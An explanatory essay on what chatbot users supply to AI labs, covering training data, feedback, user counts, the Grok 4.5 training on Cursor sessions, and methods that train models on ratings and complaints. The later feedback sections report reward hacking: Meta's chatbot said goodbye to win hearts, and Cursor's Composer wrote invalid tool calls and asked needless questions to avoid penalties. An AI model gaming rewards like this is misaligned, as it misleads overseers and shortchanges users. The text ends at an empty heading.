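# What users contribute to AI labs beyond payment: data, feedback and market-share signals

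## What users give AI labs besides money

Most people who use a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude pay nothing for it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Roughly eleven users in twelve therefore pay nothing. They still give the company text and code to train on, feedback on its answers, a large user count to show investors, and a pool of possible customers. They also cost it money, because every answer takes computing power.

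Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. These labs compete to build more capable models sooner, and many people think this race is dangerous. Anthropic itself warned in its IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

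Someone who fears the AI race may still use a free chatbot every day and wonder whether they are contributing to it. In *Using older AI models as a form of boycott*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sympathiser of PauseAI (a campaign to halt the development of more powerful models) says they use ChatGPT a lot for research and suspect that this creates demand for the next model. They ask whether keeping to older models would avoid this. Someone who pays a few dollars a month is in much the same position, because money is only one of the things users give labs. Both users contribute to the race to some extent, and how much depends on what their use supplies and what they fear about the race.

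### What passes from user to lab

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a script that renames the photos in a folder by date. The script puts the day before the month, so the files sort in the wrong order. The user explains the mistake, gets a corrected script, keeps it, and clicks the thumbs-up.

The lab now holds some conversation data, which includes what the user typed or uploaded, what the model answered and, if this happened in a coding tool, the record of the session. OpenAI may use prompts, responses, images and files to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. The thumbs-up is explicit feedback, which the user gave on purpose. The complaint about the dates and the user's decision to keep the corrected script are implicit feedback, because the lab can infer from them how good the answers were even though the user wasn't trying to rate them.

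A lab records when people log in and use its product, and which features they use. It uses this activity data to count its weekly active users, the number of people or accounts that used the product at least once in a week. The count doesn't depend on what users ask about, so a person who switches off training on their chats is still included in the 1.2 billion weekly active users.

A lab that sells adverts can earn money from free users' attention, even if it doesn't train on what they type. Anthropic has chosen not to sell adverts in Claude. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company says that its revenue comes from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions, and that it wants to widen access without selling users' attention or data to advertisers.

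Free users can also become paying customers or bring in others who pay. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) reports that OpenAI had over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users in February 2026, and more than 100 million paying users in total by December. Weekly users grew from about 900 million to 1.2 billion over the same period, so the number of paying users grew about twice as fast as the number of users overall. This is consistent with free users upgrading, though the figures don't show how many of the new paying users started out free.

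Businesses that pay by usage bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with the company. On The Indian Express' reading of the prospectus, a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier was spending about $900 by September 2026, though this is an average from a boom year, not a forecast. Someone who uses Claude free at home and persuades their employer to buy it has probably brought Anthropic more money than their own subscription ever would.

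The lab has to weigh these contributions against its inference cost, which is what it spends on computing to answer users' requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives its own estimate that free access to Claude cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, out of a total computing bill of $8.95 billion. Free use was therefore a real expense, at up to 7% of the bill, and it isn't obvious that any given free user contributed enough to cover their share.

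The forum user's plan to keep using an older model looks weak. OpenAI's consumer data policy applies to the service whichever model answers, and the account still counts towards the weekly total. The plan might deny OpenAI a little evidence of demand for its newest model. Downloading an open model and running it at home would do much more, because the developer would receive neither the chats nor the log-ins.

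### How a conversation can end up in a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. In pre-training, the lab has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly to make better predictions more likely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which the model completes largely at random early in training and sensibly later. The model that wrote the photograph script first learned programming at this stage, from code and technical documentation.

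Post-training comes afterwards and shapes how the model answers and acts. The photograph conversation could be useful here because it pairs a request with an answer that a real user accepted, and a mistake with its correction.

People can't grade every answer a model produces in training, so labs train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The thumbs-up on the corrected script, combined with many other judgements, could help the reward model score scripts that sort properly above those that don't. The lab then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or RLAIF when an AI supplies the judgements. Anthropic used both on Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

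Inference is running a trained model to answer a request. The model's weights stay fixed during inference, so when a user corrects a chatbot's dates, the model learns nothing lasting from the correction. A later model can learn from it only if the lab trains on the conversation or on something derived from it.

AI labs say they train on data from their users. OpenAI names users among the sources of its training information, alongside the public internet, outside partners and the people it employs to write and check examples. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of what they trained on, which gives some evidence for particular models. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic answers "yes" when asked whether it trained on users' interactions with the model. It also lists "preference data" from reinforcement learning among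 its training text, but doesn't state whether users or paid raters supplied it.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers whether the company trained its flagship model on user interactions. OpenAI answers "no" for interactions with Astra itself, as one might expect for a model it had not yet released, and "yes" for interactions with its other products. It names ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and adds that it "may use" what individuals do there.

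Neither company gives an amount. This is typical of such documents. AIAL, a research group, graded 38 of them in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), mostly at C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It did so before the Astra summary came out, but it complained about wording like "may use". The summaries are good evidence that user conversations go into frontier models, but they show almost nothing about how much those conversations matter there.

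### Three kinds of account

What a lab may train on depends on the type of account, and price is a poor guide to it. Individuals can use free consumer accounts or subscribe to paid ones, such as ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month or Claude's Pro and Max plans. Business accounts, such as ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for Work, are covered by a contract with an organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic treat their APIs like business accounts, although individuals can sign up for them too. An API lets a customer's own software send requests to the model, usually at a price per token.

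Both companies have separate terms for consumers and businesses, and the consumer terms cover both free and paid individual accounts. OpenAI may train on what people put into its services for individuals unless they opt out, but by default it doesn't train on what comes through its business products or the API, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI reveals that data from free and Plus users is used* reported that subscribers' chats are available for training by default, just as free users' chats are. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company hasn't trained on API data since March 1, 2023, unless the customer chooses to share it. OpenAI invites organisations to share their data, which it uses to evaluate and train later models.

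Anthropic previously did not train on consumer chats, which had set it apart from competitors, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let users on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether to allow training on their data, including when they use its coding tool, Claude Code, through those accounts. Anthropic can keep new chats and coding sessions for five years if the user allows training, but the limit is still 30 days if the user refuses. The change did not apply to business accounts or the API.

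By default, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber gives OpenAI training data as well as $20 a month, while someone who spends two dollars putting the same questions through the API gives it no training data. An opt-out or a business contract keeps conversations out of training, but payment alone does not. There are exceptions even then; for instance, clicking the thumbs-up in Claude can make the chat available for training. Users with an opt-out or a business contract still count in the lab's user statistics.

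### Pace and position

Anything a user supplies can affect the race by changing how fast the whole frontier advances (the pace effect) or one lab's standing among its rivals (the position effect).

If a free ChatGPT user moves to Claude, as campaigners urged people to do in the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT, OpenAI loses everything that user supplies in a year and Anthropic gains it. The gap between the two companies shifts by twice that amount, while the total that frontier labs receive stays the same. If the user instead gives up chatbots altogether, the gap shifts by half as much, and the total falls by what the user would have supplied.

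This arithmetic is crude because it assumes that both labs get the same benefit from a unit, and that OpenAI doesn't respond to losing users by working faster. If it does, switching speeds up AI development, which is what the user least wanted. The arithmetic also assumes that the user is a net benefit to the lab. A free user who costs more in inference than they bring in counts as a negative unit, so leaving for a rival slightly helps the lab they meant to punish.

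For someone choosing between a lab they think is safer and no lab at all, the two effects can favor different choices. If they think the main danger is that a careless company will be first to build very powerful systems, then the labs' relative position matters most, and using the more careful lab's products helps very slightly more than abstaining. If they think all the labs are moving too fast for anyone to keep such systems under control, then a careful lab that keeps up with the others is part of the problem, and abstaining is better.

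In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger thezvi concludes that Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-first company, would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. On the same reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop" by using its models to build better models. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill went on training, research and internal use rather than on serving customers.

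Some of that research concerns safety, and caution does sometimes slow Anthropic down. The Indian Express reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. This could reasonably persuade a user who cares mainly about which lab leads to move to Claude, but one who cares mainly about how fast the race goes would still be moving to another competitor in it.

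## How conversations and coding sessions become training data

When a user switches from one lab to another, the new lab receives their future conversations and may train on some of them. Labs give only an outline of how conversations become training data. Some confirm that they clean the data before training on it, but much of the rest is inferred from how engineers generally train models.

Coding sessions are the most informative example because they contain much more than a chat does. Take a developer whose online shop sometimes charges customers twice. She asks a coding agent (a model that can read files, run commands and change code on its own) to fix the bug. The agent searches the payment code, makes a change, runs the shop's tests, finds that one fails and tries again. She reminds it that refunds must still work. It makes another attempt, and she accepts the result.

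### From session to training set

A developer may type only fifty words in a coding session, but the record can run to tens of thousands because it also includes the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and their results. In July 2026 a security researcher reported that the coding tool Grok Build was uploading much more of customers' code than it needed for their tasks, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX and the maker of the Grok models, promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then. It also said that it never kept code or session records from customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider stores nothing after answering. The promise suggests that SpaceXAI had stored the other customers' data, but not that it had trained on it.

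Labs have good reason to remove personal details from a session before training on it. SpaceXAI confirms that it does this, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) says only that its filters "reduce" personal information. A filter can recognise an email address or a card number by its form, but it would have more trouble with a note in a shop's code about which customer complained and why. SpaceXAI also confirms that it filters for quality and safety, and that opt-outs and privacy settings limit what it uses.

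Outsiders mostly have to infer how a lab chooses among the remaining sessions. Many sessions are unfinished, repetitive or wrong, so a lab would probably prefer those that ended well, such as the shop repair with its passing tests, and drop near-copies. SpaceXAI says it curates its data but gives no criteria. Selection can also go wrong. *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from the AI code editor company Cursor, discloses that an earlier copy of Cursor's own code accidentally got into the model's training data.

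The simplest way to use a selected session is to train the model to imitate it by predicting it token by token, as in pre-training. This makes the model slightly better at reading payment code before changing it, or at trying again after a failed test. SpaceXAI and Cursor confirm that they have trained on coding sessions. OpenAI and Anthropic train on user interactions but don't describe what form those interactions take in training.

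A lab could also turn the session into a task for reinforcement learning. It would restore the shop's code to its state before the repair and have a new model attempt the developer's request many times. A program would check whether each attempt stopped the double charges and left refunds working, and training would make the model more likely to repeat the steps in successful attempts. This requires a copy of the code and a reliable check, and most conversations have neither. Cursor describes training on tasks that a program can check this way, but it doesn't say that any came from customers' sessions.

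A lab could also use the repair as a test question for new models. OpenAI uses data that organisations share with it for this purpose, among others. A lab has to keep test questions out of its training data because a model may memorise the answers. Cursor left its own test, CursorBench, out of its published results for Grok 4.5 because the stray copy of Cursor's code had given the model an advantage of unknown size.

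### Grok 4.5 and the Cursor data

Grok 4.5 is the clearest documented case of a frontier model trained on user sessions. SpaceXAI and Cursor trained it together and released it in July 2026. Cursor says the training included trillions of tokens from its records of developers working with code, software tools and AI agents.

The companies had announced a partnership in April. SpaceX would help Cursor train coding models and could buy the company for $60 billion by the end of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). If SpaceX didn't buy Cursor, it would pay $10 billion for the collaboration. When Cursor announced the partnership, it said a shortage of computing power was holding back its training and that it would now use Colossus, SpaceXAI's computing infrastructure, but it didn't mention data.

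SpaceX announced in June that it would go ahead with the purchase. Fortune (2026) reported that it wanted a strong coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX paid the $60 billion entirely in stock, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), and the purchase closed on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). SpaceXAI had therefore trained Grok 4.5 on Cursor's data and released it five weeks before SpaceX owned Cursor.

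The $60 billion bought a product, its customers and its staff as well as the data. The $10 billion is closer to a price for the data, because SpaceX would have owed it for the collaboration alone, but the reported terms don't separate the data from the rest of the companies' joint work.

If an average session ran to 100,000 tokens, a plausible assumption for an agent that reads many files, each trillion tokens would take ten million sessions. Much of this text would be existing code and program output, and developers would have written only a small part of it to their agents. Cursor says the model learned from the software itself as well as from the exchanges.

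SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes this stage as "supplemental training" on anonymised records of Cursor use, meant to improve the model's coding and its work as an agent. Trillions of tokens would be unusual for post-training, so the companies probably used most of the sessions as text for the model to imitate. For the total amount of text, SpaceXAI ticked the highest box on its public summary form, "more than 10 trillion" tokens, which has no upper limit. The Cursor data's share of that total is unknown.

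The summary is also a poor guide for people who used Cursor. SpaceXAI describes only interactions with Grok in the part on user data. It mentions Cursor in a separate note on the text used to turn Grok 4.5 into Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI dated the form 12 August, two days before the purchase closed, so Cursor's users were still another company's customers. Someone who reads only a lab's answers about its own users could easily miss data from a partner.

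Neither company has published a comparison of two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the Cursor data, so outsiders cannot tell how much the data improved Grok. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 resolved 53% of the problems in DeepSWE 1.1, a test of repairing software, against 44% for the older Grok 4.3. But Grok 4.5 also did much better on GDPval, which rates professional documents and analyses. It scored 1,539 to Grok 4.3's 1,085, and records of programmers at work seem unlikely to explain most of that gain. The companies also trained Grok 4.5 on research papers, science problems and difficult new reinforcement learning tasks, any of which could account for part of either gain.

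Axios reported that SpaceXAI claimed Grok 4.5 beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models on speed, price and performance, but not their largest and latest ones. If the Cursor data mattered, it most likely did so by helping a lab that was behind in coding catch up with rivals that already had popular coding tools. A closer competitor might also push those rivals to work faster, but this case gives no direct evidence of that.

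### OpenAI's withdrawal and return

Developers could also use OpenAI's models inside Cursor, which OpenAI had worked with for nearly four years. Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to end the arrangement and proposed cutting off access on 12 November. It would supply no new models before then.

OpenAI gave its reasons in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken agreements with OpenAI before. According to OpenAI, Twitter breached a contract after Musk bought it, and Musk admitted under oath that xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also had to decide quickly, because its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership. It added that its forthcoming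 model, Astra, made it more accountable for how customers used its technology.

Analysts at the market research firm IDC (2026) raised the possibility that SpaceXAI would train Grok on answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not say that it feared this. Training one model on another's answers, called distillation, can pass on some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its weights. Cursor handled many of OpenAI's answers to hard programming problems, and its new owner made a competing model. IDC also noted that nobody had accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models.

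The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the November deadline and announced a new agreement on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). SpaceX had just renamed Cursor "Grok Build", the name of its own earlier tool, and the editor now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family. OpenAI said the deal includes stronger protections on how others can use its models and their outputs. The mention of outputs makes IDC's reading more plausible, although OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

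The dispute matters to anyone who chooses a model to favour one lab over another. A developer who picked an OpenAI model inside Cursor was paying for OpenAI's technology, but Cursor held the record of the session. Cursor hasn't said which models its agents were running in the sessions used to train Grok 4.5, so some developers may have helped train Grok while deliberately using a different model.

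### Learning from use without training on it

Labs can also learn from patterns across many sessions without training a model on their text. If thousands of developers have to remind an agent about refunds, a lab that notices how common the problem is can fix the agent's instructions, write a new test, or commission training tasks about payments.

*Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues, describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built for this kind of analysis. Claude notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic and language. A program groups similar conversations, and Claude writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Claude then arranges the groups under broader headings. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. In a sample of a million conversations, web and mobile app development was the most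 common use, at over 10%.

At the time, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default, but it could still learn from them what people wanted from Claude. The researchers also report that Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines and spot harmless conversations that its safety filters had flagged by mistake.

OpenAI's equivalent is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), which used automated classifiers to label about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts so that no researcher had to read them. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming. Writing was much more common, and in about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for example by editing or translating it.

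A product team could act on a result like that by testing how well a model edits a draft without losing the writer's meaning, as well as how well it writes from scratch. This is an inference, since the study doesn't link any product change or test to its findings. The researchers excluded people who had opted out of training from the study.

### Tasks that need no users

A lab that can't get user sessions may be able to make its own tasks. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified a problem and a way to verify the solution, and large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the training environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

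Ordinary user requests are often too easy for this purpose. Many reinforcement learning methods have a model attempt the same task several times and compare the scores. If a success earns one point and a failure none, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and falls to about 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time. If the model always succeeds or always fails, the variance is zero, and comparing the scores doesn't show which attempts to reinforce. Cursor reports the same difficulty and says it had to design many problems that even frontier models failed.

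Labs show no sign of running out of hard tasks that a program can check. In ProgramBench, one of the tests in SpaceXAI's model card, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation, without seeing the source code. The three models listed passed between 57% and 60% of the individual checks, but no model tested had completely rebuilt more than 0.5% of the programs. A lab could generate many more such tasks from existing software without using customers' sessions.

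Labs can check even some forms of honesty this way. SpaceXAI has an internal test that compares what an agent claims to have done with the files it left behind. If the shop developer's agent falsely claimed to have run the refund tests, she might notice, but a program could detect it without her.

Even so, labs that make synthetic data continue to use real sessions. Cursor says the extra training for Grok 4.6 included curated data generated by models, and SpaceXAI lists anonymised Cursor data for the same stage. SpaceXAI says it uses synthetic data particularly where specialised material is scarce.

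Outsiders can't easily tell how far synthetic data has replaced user data. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor built its previous coding model, Composer 2.5, from an existing model called Kimi, and that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an index of coding agents. But Cursor hasn't disclosed what further data it used, so outsiders can't credit the model's success to either user data or synthetic data.

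Synthetic tasks may also depend on users indirectly. Cursor says it used its previous model to speed up work on the next one, for example in the agents that built environments. If an earlier model learned from developers' sessions, some of what it learned could shape the tasks it builds for its successor. An individual user's influence would presumably be very small by then, and no published work measures it.

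Real users are hardest to replace on tasks where nobody can write a test for success in advance. People give vague instructions, change their minds halfway, and reject a working solution because it doesn't suit the rest of the project. Labs can pay people to supply some of this behavior, and SpaceXAI says its employees and paid "tutors" create training data where nothing suitable exists. But paid staff have to imagine what customers will want. The shop developer mentioned refunds only after she had seen the agent's first repair, and an engineer inventing the same task would have had to think of refunds beforehand.

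## How ratings, edits and follow-up messages train models

When the shop developer reminded her agent about refunds, she was also giving feedback on its first repair. A lab can train on implicit feedback like this as well as on explicit ratings such as thumbs-ups. Most of the published detail about this training comes from Meta, Cursor and university researchers.

### How a reaction becomes a score

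To train a reward model in the usual way, a lab shows people two answers to the same request and records which they prefer. The reward model learns to give answers scores that would predict those choices. If it scores answer a above answer b by d points, the predicted probability that a person prefers a is the logistic function of d:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score(a) − score(b)

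The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta uses it for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each recorded choice, the training program calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice, and adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce it. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by one point and 1.31 when the rejected answer does, so the weights are corrected most when the reward model confidently favored the rejected answer.

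A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score means little without the scores of other answers to the same request.

Most users react only to the answer they got, if they react at all, and never compare two answers. A lab can still train a classifier that reads a conversation and an answer and predicts how likely the user is to click a heart or a thumbs-up. These clicks are harder to learn from than comparisons, because the user may have clicked the heart for this answer, for an earlier one, or because the whole chat went well.

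Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when trained on reactions to single answers instead of comparisons between two. They took a public dataset in which people had chosen between two answers, randomly removed one answer from each pair, and labelled the other good or bad according to the original choice. The model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the intact pairs, and the gap shrank as they added data. This test was easier than learning from real single reactions, because the labels came from people who had seen both answers.

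### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues also ran the experiment on real users of Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. Users can press and hold an answer to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers collected a million conversations, including 100,000 with a heart, which would take about 100 million messages to gather at that rate. They trained a reward model called P[Love] to predict which answers would get a heart.

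Meta chose hearts partly because they are correlated with users coming back. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-ups. These are correlations, though the researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day.

P[Love] was useful even before anyone trained a chatbot with it. The researchers used it to score answers from ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its scores had a 0.95 correlation with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. Meta could therefore use it to block an update that users would like less, which means hearts can influence which model a company releases even if no chatbot trains on them.

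They then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 using P[Love] alongside two reward models that had learned from trained annotators, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The chatbot wrote four answers to each request, a reward model picked the best, and training made the chatbot more likely to answer that way. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from its starting point. The researchers made three versions, all with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, that differed only in the weight on P[Love].

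| Weight on P[Love] | Love Reactions in live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The live results come from an A/B test in which Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and compared their reactions. The 28% rise in hearts is statistically significant, but hearts are rare, so the increase is from 100 to about 128 per 100,000 messages.

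Han and colleagues write that hearts rose while the model maintained helpfulness and safety, but in their own results, the helpfulness score of the version with the most weight on hearts fell by 16%. These scores have no natural zero, so this doesn't mean its answers were 16% less helpful, but helpfulness clearly got worse.

The "bye" column shows reward hacking, which is when a model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. People often leave a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The trained chatbots learned to say goodbye. In one example, the chatbot answers a user's greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts also ended answers with a question about half as often as the baseline.

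Love Reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The researchers found that the main change was a more cheerful tone, and that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. The researchers left this bias in and relied on the safety reward to counter it.

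### Learning from what developers keep

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on what developers do with the code the model writes. In the previous section's example, the lab could see whether the shop developer kept the agent's changes to her payment code and whether she came back with a complaint.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor gives developers the current version of Composer and collects billions of tokens from their sessions. It turns their responses into rewards, updates all of the model's weights, and tests the new version, including on CursorBench. If the tests show no serious regressions, Cursor releases the new version and repeats the cycle. A developer's complaint could therefore affect the model that other developers use later the same day.

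The cycle is fast because training works best when the data comes from the same version of the model that the lab is training. With a slower cycle, Cursor would be correcting habits that a newer version no longer had. Cursor also has reason to prefer real developers over simulated ones, because it can imitate a developer's computer quite faithfully but can't imitate the developer's behavior as well.

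In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. The gains in quality are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. These gains are still better evidence of useful work than a rise in heart reactions, because a developer has usually read an edit, and often tested it, before deciding to keep it.

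Composer also learned ways to earn reward without doing the work. To read a file or run a command, it writes a request called a tool call. Cursor used to throw out examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to write them on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask the developer a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward didn't discourage it from continuing to ask, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward.

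Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users who want something done will complain. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which a developer would notice at once, but less convincing for the clarifying questions, which many developers would have taken for diligence.

### Learning from complaints

Cursor learns that something was wrong with an edit when it disappears, but a user who complains can say what was wrong. Complaints are also common. Much of the research on them uses WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the users' messages. In 26.5% of them, users tried again with feedback, such as a correction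 or a request for more detail, while only 1.25% contained praise.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) found a way to train models on users' follow-up messages without ratings or a reward model, described in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. A chatbot can often correct its answer once a user complains, so they try to train it to answer that way from the start.

The model processes its original answer twice. The first time, it has only the conversation up to that point. The second time, its prompt also includes the user's next message, as a hint about what the user wanted. It doesn't write a new answer. It calculates how probable each token of the old answer was in both cases, given the tokens before it, and the training signal for a token is the difference between the logarithms:

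signal = log P(token, with the complaint in view) − log P(token, without it)

If the signal is positive, training makes the token more likely in similar conversations. If it is negative, training makes the token less likely.

In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet," and the user complains that they said YES or NO only. Given the complaint, "YES" is still a good start, but the comma is a mistake because the answer should have ended before it.

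Suppose, using invented numbers, that the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.60 to 0.80 and lowers the probability of the comma from 0.50 to 0.02. The signal is about +0.3 for "YES" and −3.2 for the comma, so training mostly teaches the model to stop after one word. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the part that was right.

The method also handles messages that contain no feedback. When a user asked for an email to a teammate and then asked what 27 times 4 was, the second question barely changed the probabilities of the words in the email, so the model had almost nothing to learn from it. But the method can't distinguish fair complaints from malicious ones, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour by complaining whenever it behaved well.

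Researchers trained several small open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that another team had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved a little on every test. Its win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and its score on hard maths and coding questions rose from 14.0 to 15.5. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard questions. When the researchers used randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B got slightly worse at the hard questions.

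Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the same conversations halved its AlpacaEval win rate, from 37.9% to 18.9%. Older OpenAI models had written those answers, and some were worse than what Qwen could already write. If a lab already has a good model, training it to copy old answers may make it worse, while users' complaints about those answers still help.

Jin and colleagues instead had a small Llama model rewrite each answer that a user had complained about, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. They also summarised each user's past conversations into a short description of what that person liked, and gave this to the model. An AI judge then compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones and chose whichever suited the user better. Llama's win rate rose from 38.2% to 62.5%.

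Most of this gain came from training Llama on new answers it wrote itself. It reached 54.6% when it wrote them without seeing the complaints, so the complaints added about 8 points.

The same researchers also tried a method for requests that had drawn no complaint. Llama wrote 64 answers to each request, a reward model scored them using the description of the user, and training favoured the best answer over the worst. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 20.9% to 77.9%, but it also reached 77.0% with a reward model that had no information about the user. For general quality, users therefore contributed almost entirely through their questions. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained models' answers over those of the original Llama 73% to 74% of the time.

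Jin and colleagues also report that Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users were simulated; otherwise this would be the best evidence that complaints make models more capable. The researchers took 10,000 wrong maths solutions in which annotators had already found the mistake, and generated messages such as a remark that step 3 seemed to contain an error. Probably few real users can find the wrong step that reliably.

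Real complaints need a lot of filtering. Without the researchers' quality filters, the gain on the test with real users' conversations shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Those filters used reward models, so the lab already needed a good way to judge answers before it could learn much from its users' judgements.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got less encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They used conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a similar collection that includes many people testing chatbots. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that users had complained about, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes not. They then trained two small models to imitate the rewrites.

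Training on answers rewritten to take WildChat users' complaints into account raised the model Vicuna-7b's score on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions, from 6.09 to 6.86. Training without the complaints raised it only to 6.38. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, training with the complaints lowered Vicuna's score from 26.0 to 23.4, while training on GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to random requests raised it to 28.7. The other model, Mistral-7B, improved on WildBench with either kind of training, but much less with the complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that users who make hard requests already state clearly what they want. A model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

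They also found that many of the prompts that led to praise in LMSYS were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and that users praised it when it went along. A lab that rewarded praised answers without filtering them would train the model to break its rules more often.

### When ratings become the target

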